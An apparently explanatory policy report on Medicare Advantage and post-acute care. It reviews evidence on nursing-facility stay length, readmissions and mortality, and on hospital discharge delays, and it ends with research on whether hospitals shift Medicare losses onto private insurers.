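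*Medicare Advantage enrollment and outcomes of post-acute nursing home care* looked at patients with dementia, who might be especially vulnerable to a short stay. When Medicare Advantage's share of a county's Medicare population rose by 10 percentage points, dual-eligible patients spent 1.4 more days at home, and deaths within a year did not change detectably. The study followed patients for longer than most studies did, but it measured the effect of living in a county where more Medicare patients had private plans, whether or not the patient had one.

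### When a copayment ends the stay

The strongest evidence of harm comes from traditional Medicare's copayment for nursing care, which starts on day 21 and was more than $150 a day in the years studied. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, found that day 20 was the most common day to leave. The copayment starts on the same day for everyone, whether or not they have recovered, so researchers can use it to study stays that end for financial reasons.

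Werner and colleagues focused on patients who had already used some of their 20 free days. If the widow with the broken hip uses 12 days, goes home and returns to hospital a month later, she has eight free days left for her second nursing stay. Another patient with the same condition might have 15. They used the number of days already used as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the length of the stay but should not otherwise affect the outcome. For each day already used, the next stay was about 0.3 days shorter.

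In a sample of 291,134 nursing stays between 2012 and 2016, each day cut from a stay raised the readmission rate within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points, and the rate within 30 days of leaving the nursing facility by 0.9 points. The increase after leaving hospital was larger for patients with hip fractures (2.2 points per day) and heart failure (1.7 points). Medicare saved $591 on the nursing stay for each day cut, but spent $179 more in the 90 days afterward, which offset about 30 percent of the saving.

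These patients were much sicker than average. About 29 percent returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 14 percent of all nursing facility patients. People who have used more of their free days may also be sicker than those who have used fewer. But the results held when the researchers grouped patients by number of illnesses, and when they included only patients with more than 30 days between nursing stays.

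The sample could also exaggerate the harm because it included only patients who left by day 40 of their benefit period. Someone who entered on day 35 was included only if she left within a few days, and one reason to leave that quickly is a return to hospital. The 0.9-point estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because it excludes patients who went directly from the nursing facility back to hospital.

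Readmissions fell in Roy and colleagues' study, even though stays were 6.3 days shorter. If each lost day added 1.5 points for every patient, readmissions would have risen by more than nine points. Private plans may prevent some readmissions in other ways, for example by having nurses follow up with patients at home. The two studies also cover different patients, and the plans may have shortened stays mostly for people who were ready to leave.

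A later study by some of the same researchers, *The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023), supports that last explanation. It used Medicare Advantage's share of each county's Medicare population as an instrument for length of stay. Where these private plans have a larger share, nursing facilities tend to shorten stays for everyone, including patients in traditional Medicare, whose insurer has not asked for it. This let the researchers study shorter stays among people who had not chosen a private plan. The method assumes that local Medicare Advantage enrollment affects these patients only through the length of their stay. If it also changes how hospitals treat them or how many nurses a facility employs, the estimate includes those effects too.

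An extra day reduced readmissions only slightly on average, and the savings from fewer readmissions did not cover the cost of the day. That favors the insurers, at least on Medicare's spending. But the most medically complex patients benefited more from an extra day, and so did patients whose stays were shorter for reasons other than their health. A copayment is one such reason, and the copayment study measured its effect.

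A case manager with a forecast could shorten stays in either way. If she uses it to identify patients who have recovered and no longer need the bed, the average results for Medicare Advantage are a reasonable guide. If coverage ends around the forecast date regardless of the patient's condition, as Frances Walter's did, the copayment study is a better guide.

Another copayment study, *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans*, found no comparable harm. It followed seven plans that began charging $25 to $150 from the first day of a nursing stay. Nursing days fell by 87 per 100 hospitalized members relative to similar plans, and the number of hospital days did not change significantly. But the reduction was less than one day per patient, so if each day cut raised readmissions by 1.5 percentage points, there would be only about 1.3 extra readmissions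 per 100 patients, which might not show up in the total number of hospital days.

### Ohio retirees who left a private plan

In 2015, Ohio's retired public employees on Medicare who received state health benefits had to be in a Humana Medicare Advantage plan. The next year, the retirement system gave them money to buy their own coverage, and about three-quarters moved to traditional Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) compared these retirees with other Humana members in Ohio and with retired public employees in Kentucky, who had to stay in a Humana plan. Because the retirement system caused the change, the comparison did not depend on healthier people choosing one program over the other.

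The researchers studied patients with a stroke or a hip or leg fracture. Before the change, 5 percent of the Ohio retirees went to inpatient rehabilitation, the more intensive setting. That share rose by 9.7 percentage points relative to other Humana members in Ohio. The overall share receiving any post-acute care did not change, so the study mainly compares types of care, not longer and shorter nursing stays.

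Readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, but the study was too small to rule out important effects. It included 2,373 hospital stays by Ohio retirees over the two years. Before the change, about 7 percent of these patients died within 30 days. The results were consistent with anything from 1.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients after the change to 4 more, relative to other Humana members in Ohio.

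Larger studies of the same conditions have since found more deaths with less intensive care. *Association of Medicare Advantage Enrollment With Post‐Acute Care Use*, published in 2026, covered about 148,000 hospital stays for stroke and 126,000 for hip fracture in counties where Medicare Advantage grew quickly between 2012 and 2017. Medicare Advantage members were 8.9 percentage points less likely to go to inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke and 14.4 points less likely after a hip fracture. Their death rate was 0.6 points higher in the 30 days after a stroke and 1.3 points higher in the 90 days after a hip fracture. In areas where at least a third of patients had typically gone to inpatient rehabilitation, their 90-day death rate was 2.0 points higher for stroke and 2.3 points higher for hip fracture.

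Readmissions in that study were slightly lower among plan members, even though more of them died. Patients who die soon after discharge cannot be readmitted, and some deteriorate without going back to hospital, so anyone looking only at readmissions would have concluded that the plans did better.

The same pattern appeared when 55 hospitals closed their rehabilitation units and sent more patients to nursing facilities. *Comparative Effectiveness of Inpatient Rehabilitation Versus Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2025) found no significant difference in readmissions, but reported increases in 90-day mortality of 6.5 percent for stroke and 5.8 percent for hip fracture. The researchers caution that unmeasured differences between patients could explain part of these increases. The findings are relevant to naviHealth's decisions because it denied most requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June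 2024. They don't contradict Roy and colleagues, who excluded patients sent to inpatient rehabilitation.

### Harms that an average can hide

| Study | Patients | Period | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | People with no hospital, nursing facility or home health care in the previous 100 days | 100 days after leaving hospital | Readmission, death, days outside institutions, independence at the end of the first stay |
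| Werner and colleagues, copayment study | Sicker patients in traditional Medicare, excluding dual-eligible people | Up to 90 days after leaving the hospital or nursing facility | Readmission, Medicare payments, discharge without death or further care for 30 days |
| Werner and colleagues, local enrollment study | Nursing facility patients in traditional Medicare | Short term | Readmission, costs |
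| Huckfeldt and colleagues | Retired public employees with a stroke or fracture | 30 days after leaving hospital | Readmission, death, where patients spent their days |

*The patients and outcomes that each study could observe.*

Roy and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect even a small rise in average deaths. Its main weakness is that it excluded people with recent hospital stays, the group in which the copayment study found harm. It also had little information about whether patients had someone to help them at home.

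The average readmission rate can fall even if the rate rises for one group. Suppose a fifth of patients live alone, and shorter stays raise their readmission rate by 3 percentage points. If the rate falls by 2.6 points among everyone else, the overall rate still falls by 1.5 points, as Roy and colleagues found. The figures for the two groups are invented, but they are consistent with the published average. Separate results for people who live alone would show whether their readmissions rose.

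Readmission and death are also poor measures of whether a patient can climb her stairs, and the evidence on recovery depends on who reports it. In Roy and colleagues' study, assessments by nursing facilities and home health agencies showed slightly more improvement among private plan members. Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023), in *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage*, used reports from 2,357 patients and found the opposite. Fewer plan members said their functioning had improved during post-acute care. Their sample was far smaller, and people in the two programs may have differed at the start. An assessment at discharge cannot show how someone manages at home, and neither study followed the same patients' daily functioning for months after a plan ended their coverage.

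No study in the table isolates the effect of an algorithm. Roy and colleagues combined plans regardless of their software or how strictly they reviewed care. The Ohio change came in 2016, a year before Humana started using naviHealth. Even if the average Medicare Advantage plan shortens stays safely, a particular forecast, or a strict target for keeping to it, could still cause harm.

Even a perfect comparison of patients' health would miss some costs to third parties. Roy and colleagues count a day at home as a good outcome even if a daughter misses work that day to help her mother wash and dress. Their 100 days start when the patient leaves hospital, so they exclude time spent there waiting for a nursing bed or an insurer's approval. MedPAC's *MA effects on providers* (2026) estimates that private plan members who go on to a nursing facility spend 19.6 percent longer in hospital first than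 comparable patients in traditional Medicare.

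## Hospitals that cannot discharge their patients

MedPAC's estimate of 19.6 percent amounts to 1.4 extra days in a hospital bed. Suppose the widow with the broken hip belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. On Tuesday her doctors decide that she is ready for a nursing facility, and a discharge planner asks the plan to approve a stay there. The planner must also find a facility that has a free bed, belongs to the plan's network and will take her. The plan approves the stay on Wednesday afternoon, but by then the facility the planner found has given the bed to someone else. The planner finds another facility, and the widow leaves on Thursday.

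### Who pays for the two extra days

If the plan pays by the case, the hospital receives about $14,550 whether she leaves on Tuesday or Thursday. Plans usually seem to pay this way. According to MedPAC, they commonly pay most hospitals a fixed sum per stay, based on traditional Medicare's diagnosis groups, and pay critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, by the day. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes older interview research that describes the fixed payment as "by far the most common" method. The contracts are private, and neither source gives the percentage that pay by the case.

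The widow may pay for the delay too. Plans commonly charge a daily copayment for hospital care, for example $200. If hers still applies after Tuesday, she pays $400 more for the two extra days and the plan pays $400 less, while the hospital receives the same total. The plan can therefore save money from the delay even if she later uses every nursing day it approved.

Estimates of what each day of waiting for discharge costs the hospital differ widely. In *Transitions from Acute Care to Post-Acute Care (TACPAC) Task Force* (2025), the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association counted more than 2,000 patients waiting each day, at a cost of over $400 million a year, or about $550 per patient per day. Figures from New York hospitals in Becker's Hospital Review's *60,000 discharge delay days* work out to about $2,800. The New York patients waited almost two months on average, and those with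 complex medical or behavioral conditions waited longest, so their care probably cost more. The two figures may also include different costs. An estimate that includes each patient's share of the building and night staff is much higher than one that counts only what the hospital would save if the patient left. MedPAC expects costs to rise proportionally less than length of stay because some of them are fixed.

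Traditional Medicare does not pay hospitals extra for the days patients spend waiting to be discharged either. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) urged Congress to create a temporary daily payment for those days.

### How much longer patients stay

The largest study, by McGarry and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in September 2025, examined 89.3 million Medicare hospital stays between 2017 and the third quarter of 2023. Over that period the average stay rose from 6.0 to 7.1 days in Medicare Advantage and from 5.8 to 6.3 days in traditional Medicare, according to the AHA's summary, *Study: MA beneficiaries’ hospital stays longer than those under Traditional Medicare*.

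AJMC's *Medicare Advantage Patients More Likely to Experience Extended Hospital Stays Post COVID-19* (2025) reports that the share of hospital stays lasting at least 14 days also rose, from 6.7 to 8.8 percent in Medicare Advantage and from 5.9 to 6.5 percent in traditional Medicare. After adjusting for demographics and the hospital, McGarry and colleagues found that Medicare Advantage stays in 2023 were 19.5 percent more likely to last that long than traditional Medicare stays. Among patients who went on to a nursing facility, the difference was 3.1 percentage points.

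The researchers estimated that extended stays added 1.8 million bed-days in 2022. That is an average of about a third of a day for each of the year's 5.9 million Medicare Advantage admissions, or enough to fill about 4,900 beds all year. At the Massachusetts and New York costs per day, the added days would cost roughly $1 billion to $5 billion.

A change in billing could produce part of this increase without anyone waiting longer, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Plans sometimes pay for a short visit as outpatient observation, which removes it from the inpatient records and raises the average length of the remaining stays. To raise the share of 14-day stays from 6.7 to 8.8 percent this way, plans would have had to reclassify almost a quarter of their admissions. Hammond and Stensland (2024), in *Differences in Hospital Use Between Medicare Advantage and Fee-For-Service Patients*,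 also thought observation billing was an unlikely explanation, because the gap was widest among patients going to nursing facilities.

Hospitals have publicized a larger estimate. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that Medicare Advantage patients bound for a nursing facility in 2022 had a median hospital stay of nine days, compared with six in traditional Medicare. A coalition that includes the main hospital associations commissioned the analysis, according to Becker's *Medicare Advantage members have longer hospital stays than those with traditional Medicare*. NORC adjusted for age but not for illness, and AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the study "deeply flawed".

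| Source | Year of data | Difference before a nursing facility stay | What the comparison holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Stensland | 2019–2021 | 1.2 days | Hospital, diagnosis group |
| MedPAC | Fiscal 2024 | 1.4 days | Hospital, diagnosis group |
| NORC, in Becker’s | 2022 | 3 days, between medians | Age |
| McGarry and colleagues, in AJMC | 2023 | 3.1 points more likely to stay 14 days or longer | Hospital, demographics |

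*How much longer Medicare Advantage patients stay in hospital before going to a nursing facility.*

MedPAC, which has no stake in the dispute between hospitals and insurers, estimates a difference about half as large as NORC's. The difference is still large for a single patient, and for those going to inpatient rehabilitation it was 2.3 days.

### Why Medicare Advantage patients wait longer

Insurers blame a shortage of nursing beds for delayed discharges. Plan representatives told MedPAC that in some markets a bed is hard to find whatever insurance the patient has. *Skilled Nursing Facility Network Capacity and Hospital Length of Stay* (Prusynski, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this explanation on 3.3 million hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, all in traditional Medicare. It grouped hospitals and nursing facilities into 421 markets by how many patients they shared, then compared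 months within each market. When facilities had one more hour of nursing staff per patient per day, hospital stays were 3.5 percent shorter, or about six hours. An extra hour is a large increase, almost 30 percent of the facilities' average of 3.4 hours. The share of beds that were full made no detectable difference to length of stay.

Staffing therefore affects hospital stays, but by much less than 19.6 percent. A nurse shortage should delay patients in both programs, so it could explain why plan members wait longer than other patients at the same hospital only if facilities admit the others first.

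The pandemic explains less of the recent gap than of the earlier one. *Trends in hospital discharge outcomes among high-risk Medicare beneficiaries* (2025) found that patients with COVID-19 at first stayed in the hospital for 8.3 days, compared with 4.6 for other patients, but that most differences in outcomes had disappeared by mid-2022. The gap MedPAC reported is for fiscal 2024. The pandemic may still contribute to it, because it left some nursing facilities with fewer staff and beds.

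Plan members who go to nursing facilities may also be sicker. Brian Ellsworth, an executive at a company that manages senior care, suggests in Skilled Nursing News' *Slower Hospital Discharge of Medicare Advantage Patients Shapes SNF Admissions Practices* that plans send more of their healthier patients straight home with visiting nurses. That would leave facilities with the patients who take longest to stabilize. But the gap fell only from 22.3 to 19.6 percent when MedPAC compared patients in the same hospital and diagnosis group. Diagnosis groups reflect severity but not much about frailty or whether a patient has someone at home, so this explanation could account for some of the remaining gap.

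Differences by discharge destination suggest that most of the delay comes from arranging the next place of care. Plan members who went home without any services stayed only 0.2 days longer than similar patients in traditional Medicare. If plan members generally recovered more slowly, the gap should be larger for this group too.

Medicare Advantage could slow the transfer in two ways. Hospital representatives told MedPAC that authorization can take several days, and even an approved patient may find that no facility in the plan's network has a bed. Discharge planners told MedPAC's staff that plan members are harder to place even after the plan has approved the stay, according to Hammond and Stensland. Faster approvals would not remove that part of the delay.

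Medicare's hospital records don't distinguish between the two causes. They show when a patient arrived and left, but not when the patient was ready to leave, when the hospital asked for approval, when the plan answered or when a facility offered a bed. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, points out that NORC did not examine either cause. McGarry and colleagues wrote only that their results "may reflect insurance-related discharge barriers".

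The records also don't identify which plans used an algorithm. Software could shorten the wait by approving clear cases within minutes, or lengthen it by sending more requests to a reviewer and then to appeal. Linking the requests naviHealth handled to hospital records would show whether those patients waited longer than patients whose insurers used another reviewer.

Some evidence goes against the idea that plans delay discharges on purpose. At critical access hospitals, where plans commonly pay for each additional day, their members stayed 11.8 percent longer than traditional Medicare patients, compared with 11.2 percent longer at other hospitals. If plans were deliberately prolonging stays when the hospital bore the cost, the gap should have been smaller where they paid by the day. The comparison isn't decisive, because a hospital paid by the day also has less reason to press for a discharge.

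### Which patients nursing facilities admit

A nursing facility with one free bed has a financial reason to choose a patient in traditional Medicare over one in a Medicare Advantage plan. MedPAC cites industry figures in which traditional Medicare paid between 21 and 38 percent more than the plans did. If traditional Medicare pays its average of $680 a day, a plan would pay between about $490 and $560. If a day costs the facility about $517, as a 24 percent margin on $680 implies, the plan's patient brings either a small profit or a loss. The industry figures cover only some facilities and don't adjust for how much care each patient needs, but one facility also told MedPAC that some plans paid less than the cost of care, and others said they had to be careful about which plan members they admitted.

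This makes it hard to attribute the delay to one cause. If a facility prefers another patient and the widow has to wait, the bed shortage, the plan's low rate and the slow approval may all have contributed.

As Medicare Advantage enrollment has grown, facilities have found it harder to refuse plan members. One facility told MedPAC that it used to avoid Medicare Advantage because of its rates and paperwork but could no longer afford to. *Managing Managed Care* (Daddato, Drake and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with managers in Denver, notes that many facilities in competitive markets depend on plans' referrals to fill their beds.

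Some nursing facility operators have reorganized admissions. Holly Bowen, chief clinical officer of Cascadia Healthcare, which runs facilities in five western states, told Skilled Nursing News that the company has teams that can accept a patient on the day the physician sends the orders, and specialists who talk to health plans' case managers daily. Her account includes no figures on whether patients now arrive sooner. She also said that patients who wait in hospital often lose strength before they reach a nursing facility.

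Patients qualify for inpatient rehabilitation only if they are strong enough for intensive therapy. Representatives of these facilities told MedPAC that some patients deteriorate during a denial and appeal until they no longer qualify. The health plan then avoids paying for rehabilitation because of a decline that its own review may have caused.

### The patient who needs the bed

An extra day costs the hospital little if the next bed is empty. When the hospital is nearly full, it also delays someone else. The number of beds in use follows from how many patients arrive and how long they stay:

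occupied beds = admissions per day × average stay in days

A hospital with 200 beds that admits 34 patients a day for an average of 5.5 days has 187 full beds and 13 free ones on a typical day. If five of each day's patients wait an extra 1.4 days for a nursing facility, they take up seven more beds, and only six remain free. A rise of less than 4 percent in occupied beds therefore cuts the number of free beds by more than half. On a busy evening those six can fill, and new patients then stay in the emergency department after a doctor has decided to admit them, which is known as boarding. These patients may be of any age and have any insurer, and they had no part in the coverage decision.

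In Massachusetts, patients waiting for post-acute care or a psychiatric placement occupied an average of 15 percent of general medical and surgical beds over a year, according to the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association's *A Clogged System* (2023), which surveyed 55 hospitals. As a result, the association writes, people who need hospital care often wait longer in emergency departments. In October 2024, 39 hospitals reported 2,173 patients waiting for post-acute care, 1,115 of them for a nursing facility.

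Authorization probably accounts for a minority of those blocked beds. Of the patients waiting for a nursing facility, 40 percent had been waiting for 30 days or more, much longer than the several days that hospitals usually attribute to a plan's review. A count on a single day makes long waits look more common than they are, because a patient who waits a month could be counted on any of 30 days, and one who waits two days on only two. But long waits still take up most of the blocked beds, and the next patient needs a bed. A state task force listed other causes of delay, including patients with no legal decision-maker, a lack of facilities for people with complex needs, and transportation, according to the association's *Task Force Underscores Urgency to Address Capacity Constraints*. Hospitals in New York ranked the lack of anywhere to send patients as the first cause.

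Direct evidence on emergency department waits is weaker. HAP's *Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Wait Longer for Post-Acute Care* (2025), from Pennsylvania's hospital association, calls discharge delays a factor in overcrowding, and MedPAC says they could keep patients waiting for an inpatient bed. Neither measures the effect in hours. The New York survey found patients in the emergency department whose discharge was delayed by about two weeks on average. These patients would take up treatment space, but the survey did not separate out the delays that insurers caused. A study could estimate the effect on other patients' waits by comparing boarding times at the same hospital on days when more or fewer plan members were waiting for approval, since staffing and local demand would be similar.

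### How hospitals have responded

Hospital representatives told MedPAC that they had hired staff to handle authorizations and appeals and given some of this work to clinicians. The wages for this work are a cost of the review process, and the hospital pays them even when the plan eventually approves the request.

To save time, some discharge planners used to request approval for inpatient rehabilitation and a nursing facility together. They found that plans then generally refused the rehabilitation, so they stopped including the nursing facility in the request. This may improve the patient's chance of rehabilitation, but if the plan still refuses, the planner has to start looking for a nursing bed days later.

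In Massachusetts, insurers voluntarily waived prior authorization for some transfers, hospitals agreed to tell plans within 24 hours of admission if a patient would probably need post-acute care, and nursing facilities extended their admission hours. Because these measures were combined, a drop in waiting times would not show the effect of the waiver alone. A 2024 state law then set up a two-year pilot in which the state employees' plans, Medicaid and commercial insurers must decide on post-acute requests by the next business day once they have the necessary information. Federal law leaves states little power to impose such deadlines on Medicare Advantage.

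Other hospitals have left plans' networks. Becker's Hospital Review's *43 health systems dropping Medicare Advantage plans* (2026) lists contracts that ended or were due to end this year. *Medicare Advantage's 'sunk-cost' problem* (2026), also from Becker's, counts roughly 90 hospitals and health systems that have dropped some or all of their plans over three years. Hospitals often cite denials and slow payment. But insurers made the decision in some of the 43 cases, and hospitals also leave over payment rates, so that count doesn't measure how many left because of discharge delays.

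Leaving a Medicare Advantage plan's network is expensive for a hospital because members of these plans account for a quarter of all inpatient days, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Enrollees Account for 25% of all Inpatient Hospital Days*. Leaving also solves only part of the problem. The plan's members may still arrive by ambulance, and an out-of-network hospital must accept traditional Medicare's rate for their care. The plan still decides whether to pay for a nursing facility afterward.

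A contract dispute can leave patients in a plan whose network no longer includes their hospital. Members can usually change plans only at certain times of year, according to KFF Health News' *When Hospitals Ditch Medicare Advantage Plans, Thousands of Members Get To Leave*. Fred Neary, a Humana member whose five doctors belonged to a Texas health system that left the network, could switch in time because the system left during the fall enrollment period.

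Despite these costs, MedPAC found no sign that Medicare Advantage has reduced hospitals' overall profits. It compared markets where enrollment grew quickly with markets where it grew slowly, using data from 2013 to 2024 but excluding the two worst pandemic years. A 10-percentage-point rise in Medicare Advantage's share was associated with 0.5 percent less revenue and 0.9 percent lower costs, but neither change was statistically significant. There was no detectable change in operating margins either. MedPAC cautions that the markets differed in other ways, and that particular hospitals may have lost money even if the average did not change.

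The AHA objects that margins across all payers can hide how hospitals fare financially on Medicare Advantage patients. MedPAC could not check this because hospitals do not report those patients' costs and revenues separately. Hospitals may have offset the cost of the waiting days by cutting staff or other expenses, or with extra payments from plans for meeting quality targets. A loss on Medicare Advantage patients would also not show in the overall margin if higher payments from private insurers made up for it.

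## Whether hospitals recover their losses from other payers

Hospitals and employers often claim that when one payer doesn't cover a hospital's costs, the others make up the difference. During the debate over the 2025 budget law and its changes to Medicaid, hospitals warned that they would recover their losses by "securing higher reimbursements from other payers", according to press reports quoted by Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that rejects the claim. If the hospitals are right, people with insurance through their jobs pay for some of the days that Medicare Advantage patients spend waiting for a nursing bed. Otherwise, the hospital must absorb the cost or spend less on something else.

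Private insurers pay hospitals more than public programs do. *Does Shift Happen?* (Baker 2025), a review of the research, cites hospital industry figures showing that in 2018 private insurers paid 144.8 percent of the average cost of treating their patients, while Medicaid paid 89.3 percent and Medicare 86.6 percent. Economists call this difference in payment cross-subsidization, and it can exist without cost shifting.

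High private prices can even create a hospital's apparent loss on Medicare patients. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 per patient and Medicare pays it $9,500. The hospital merges with a rival, negotiates higher private prices and spends the added revenue on staff and larger rooms, which raises its costs to $11,000 per patient. Medicare now covers 86 percent of costs instead of 95 percent, although its payment hasn't changed.

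Recent price trends are similarly ambiguous. The prices private insurers pay hospitals rose 30 percent between April 2019 and April 2026, while Medicare's rates rose 21 percent, according to KFF figures in BenefitsPRO (2026). Cost shifting could explain the gap, but so could hospital mergers, which KFF's *Hospital Prices Have Risen Much Faster for Private Insurance Than Medicare* identifies as a cause of higher prices.

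### Why raising another price may not help

A hospital that already charges private insurers the most profitable price gains nothing by raising it. Let *p* be the private price, *q* the number of private patients, *c* the cost of treating a patient, *m* Medicare's payment and *N* the number of Medicare patients. Then

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *q* + (*m* − *c*) × *N*

If the hospital raises *p*, it earns more from each private patient but loses some of them, because insurers drop it from their networks or send patients elsewhere. The most profitable price is the one at which these two effects balance:

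*q* = (*p* − *c*) × private patients lost per extra dollar

Medicare's payment does not appear in this condition, so cutting it leaves the best private price where it was.

Suppose treating a patient costs a hospital $10,000, and the hospital loses 100 private patients for every $1,000 it adds to its price. At $20,000, it has 1,000 private patients and makes a $10 million profit on them. Medicare then cuts its payments to the hospital by $1 million in total. If the hospital raises its private price to $21,000, it keeps 900 private patients and its profit on them falls to $9.9 million, so it loses another $100,000.

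By contrast, a hospital that had been charging only $18,000 earns $9.6 million from 1,200 private patients. It can recover $400,000 of the lost $1 million by raising its price to $20,000. It can do this only once, because it would have no profitable increase left after a second cut.

A hospital can therefore shift costs only if it has unused market power. A nonprofit hospital might have some if it had kept prices low to benefit its community or, as Baker notes, to attract more private patients for prestige.

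Medicare cuts can also push private prices down. If a hospital is full and could fill every bed with Medicare patients, it gives up a Medicare payment for each private patient it admits. The gain from a private patient is then *p* − *m*, which replaces *p* − *c* in the condition above. In the same example, cutting Medicare's payment from $12,000 to $11,000 lowers the most profitable private price from $21,000 to $20,500, because the hospital gives up less by admitting a private patient.

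### The Medicare cuts of 1997

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 aimed to reduce the growth of Medicare spending by $115 billion, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The impact of hospitals on health care pricing decisions*. Economist Vivian Wu estimated that hospitals shifted 21 percent of the cuts to private payers between 1996 and 2000. *The Long-term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes* (Wu and Shen, 2011) repeats this figure. On average, a hospital that lost $1 million would have recovered $210,000 this way.

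Hospitals were in an unusually good position to raise prices at the time because patients and employers had turned against restrictive insurance networks, which weakened insurers in negotiations. Private prices might have risen in those years even without the Medicare cuts, so national trends are a poor test of cost shifting. Hospitals may also have had unused market power that they lack now.

White (2013), in *Contrary to Cost-Shifting Theory, Lower Medicare Hospital Payment Rates for Inpatient Care*, found the opposite over a longer period. He compared 306 regions between 1995 and 2009, using differences caused by changes in Medicare policy. Private rates grew slowly where Medicare's rates grew slowly. White estimated that a 10 percent cut in Medicare's rates would lower private rates by 3.1 to 7.7 percent, which he attributed to hospitals competing harder for private patients.

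In 2009 Medicare paid an average of $11,031 per hospital stay and private insurers paid $17,286, according to NIHCR, a health policy institute. At those rates, if Medicare cut its payments by 10 percent, a hospital would lose about $1,100 on each Medicare stay and another $540 to $1,340 on each private one. The hospital might recover some of that loss by attracting more private patients.

White and Wu later studied Medicare payment cuts between 1996 and 2009. Baker reports that they found hospitals' total revenue fell by more than the Medicare cuts alone could explain, and that hospitals reduced their operating costs by as much as their revenue fell, so profits did not change. Some hospitals may have raised private prices soon after 1997 and been unable to raise them further later, which would reconcile this result with Wu's first estimate.

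Frakt (2011) reviewed the research published since 1996 and concluded that cost shifting "can and has occurred, but usually at a relatively low rate". His best estimate, in The Incidental Economist's *How much cost shifting should we expect today?*, was that hospitals shift 20 cents of each lost dollar to other payers and cover the rest by cutting costs. By 2015, he was calling hospital cost shifting "dead" in The Incidental Economist's *Hospitals Are Wrong About Shifting Costs to Private Insurers*.

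Hospitals can probably recover some of their losses from private insurers. Medicare penalizes hospitals whose patients return too often or that score poorly on quality, and a working paper found that penalized hospitals received 1.5 percent more from private insurers. AJMC's *Working Paper Identifies Hospital Cost Shifting Resulting From Medicare Penalties* puts the increase at about $82,000 per hospital, or 56 cents for each dollar of penalty. The penalties were small, so a hospital needed only a little unused market power to recover half of them. Some hospitals may also have spent money to improve their scores and charged insurers more for better care.

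A study published in January 2026, *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variability in Commercially Negotiated Pricing for Hip and Knee*, found higher private prices for joint replacements in communities with more uninsured people. The researchers read this as consistent with cost shifting. But the study compared communities and did not track whether prices rose after hospitals lost money, and hospitals in those communities may face less competition.

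### Investment losses and uninsured patients

A Medicare cut takes money from a hospital and also makes Medicare patients less attractive to it, and the two effects are hard to separate in studies of these cuts. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, isolated the effect of losing money by studying the 2008 stock market crash. Some nonprofit hospitals lost much more than others because of how they had invested, and the size of the loss was unrelated to local unemployment.

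The average hospital did not detectably raise its prices. For a loss equal to 1 percent of annual operating costs, independent hospitals raised prices by an estimated 0.11 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that rate, a hospital would need almost 16 years to recover the loss. At the largest increase consistent with the data, recovery would take nearly five years. The price measure was imperfect because it combined private patients with Medicaid and uninsured patients, but the results were similar at hospitals with few Medicaid patients.

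Nationally ranked hospitals and the main teaching hospitals of medical schools were an exception. Independent hospitals in this group raised prices enough to recover their losses in about 2.3 years. They make up less than 10 percent of American hospitals, and insurers can't easily leave them out of a network. The evidence is weaker than for the average hospital because it depends on a change in trend. The top hospitals that lost most in the 2008 crash had been lowering their prices relative to the others before it, and stopped afterward. Hospitals with more market power by a broader measure, based on which hospitals consumers preferred, showed no statistically significant price increase.

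Patients who cannot pay are a closer parallel to patients who cannot leave, because in both cases the hospital provides care for little or no extra money and has limited freedom to refuse. Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo (2015), in *Hospitals as Insurers of Last Resort*, estimated that each additional uninsured person costs local hospitals $900 a year in uncompensated care (care that nobody pays for). They based the estimate on changes in the number of uninsured people, including cases in which states removed large groups from Medicaid.

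Hospitals absorbed about two-thirds of that cost as lower profits and passed on a third through higher rates, according to NBER's *Hospitals as Insurers of Last Resort* (2015). Northwestern University (2015) puts the absorbed share between half and three-quarters. Private insurers may not have covered all of the rest, because hospitals can also protect their profits by cutting costs.

The burden of uncompensated care fell mainly on nonprofit hospitals. A study of 359 hospital closures between 1987 and 2000 found that uncompensated care rose at nearby hospitals, according to ScienceBlog. Patients from the closed hospitals still needed treatment and went to the next emergency department.

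| Source | What hospitals lost | What happened to private prices or profits |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, in Wu and Shen | Medicare payments, 1996–2000 | Hospitals recovered 21 cents per dollar from private payers |
| White | Medicare payments, 1995–2009 | Private prices fell too |
| Working paper, in AJMC | Medicare penalties | Hospitals recovered 56 cents per dollar |
| Dranove and colleagues | Investments, 2008 | No detectable increase, except at top-ranked and main teaching hospitals |
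| Garthwaite and colleagues, in NBER | Care for uninsured patients | Hospitals absorbed about two-thirds as lower profits |

*What hospitals recovered after different kinds of losses.*

### What hospitals cut instead

A hospital that cannot raise prices can cut staff or wages, close services, delay buying equipment, let quality decline, merge or shut down. It can also record more diagnoses to get higher payments.

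After the 2008 crash, hospitals with larger losses were more likely to stop offering trauma care, emergency psychiatric care or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, all of which tend to lose money. At the average loss, the share of these three services that a hospital offered fell by two percentage points, equivalent to six in every hundred hospitals each closing one. Profitable services such as heart surgery were unaffected. Dranove and colleagues found no reduction in spending per patient or in charity care.

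Payment cuts may affect spending per patient more than investment losses do. When Medicare pays less for each patient, a hospital has less reason to spend money on attracting or treating Medicare patients, whereas an investment loss does not change how much it earns from treating another patient. Baker cites a study that linked lower Medicare payments to fewer nurses, particularly at hospitals that did not mainly serve poor patients.

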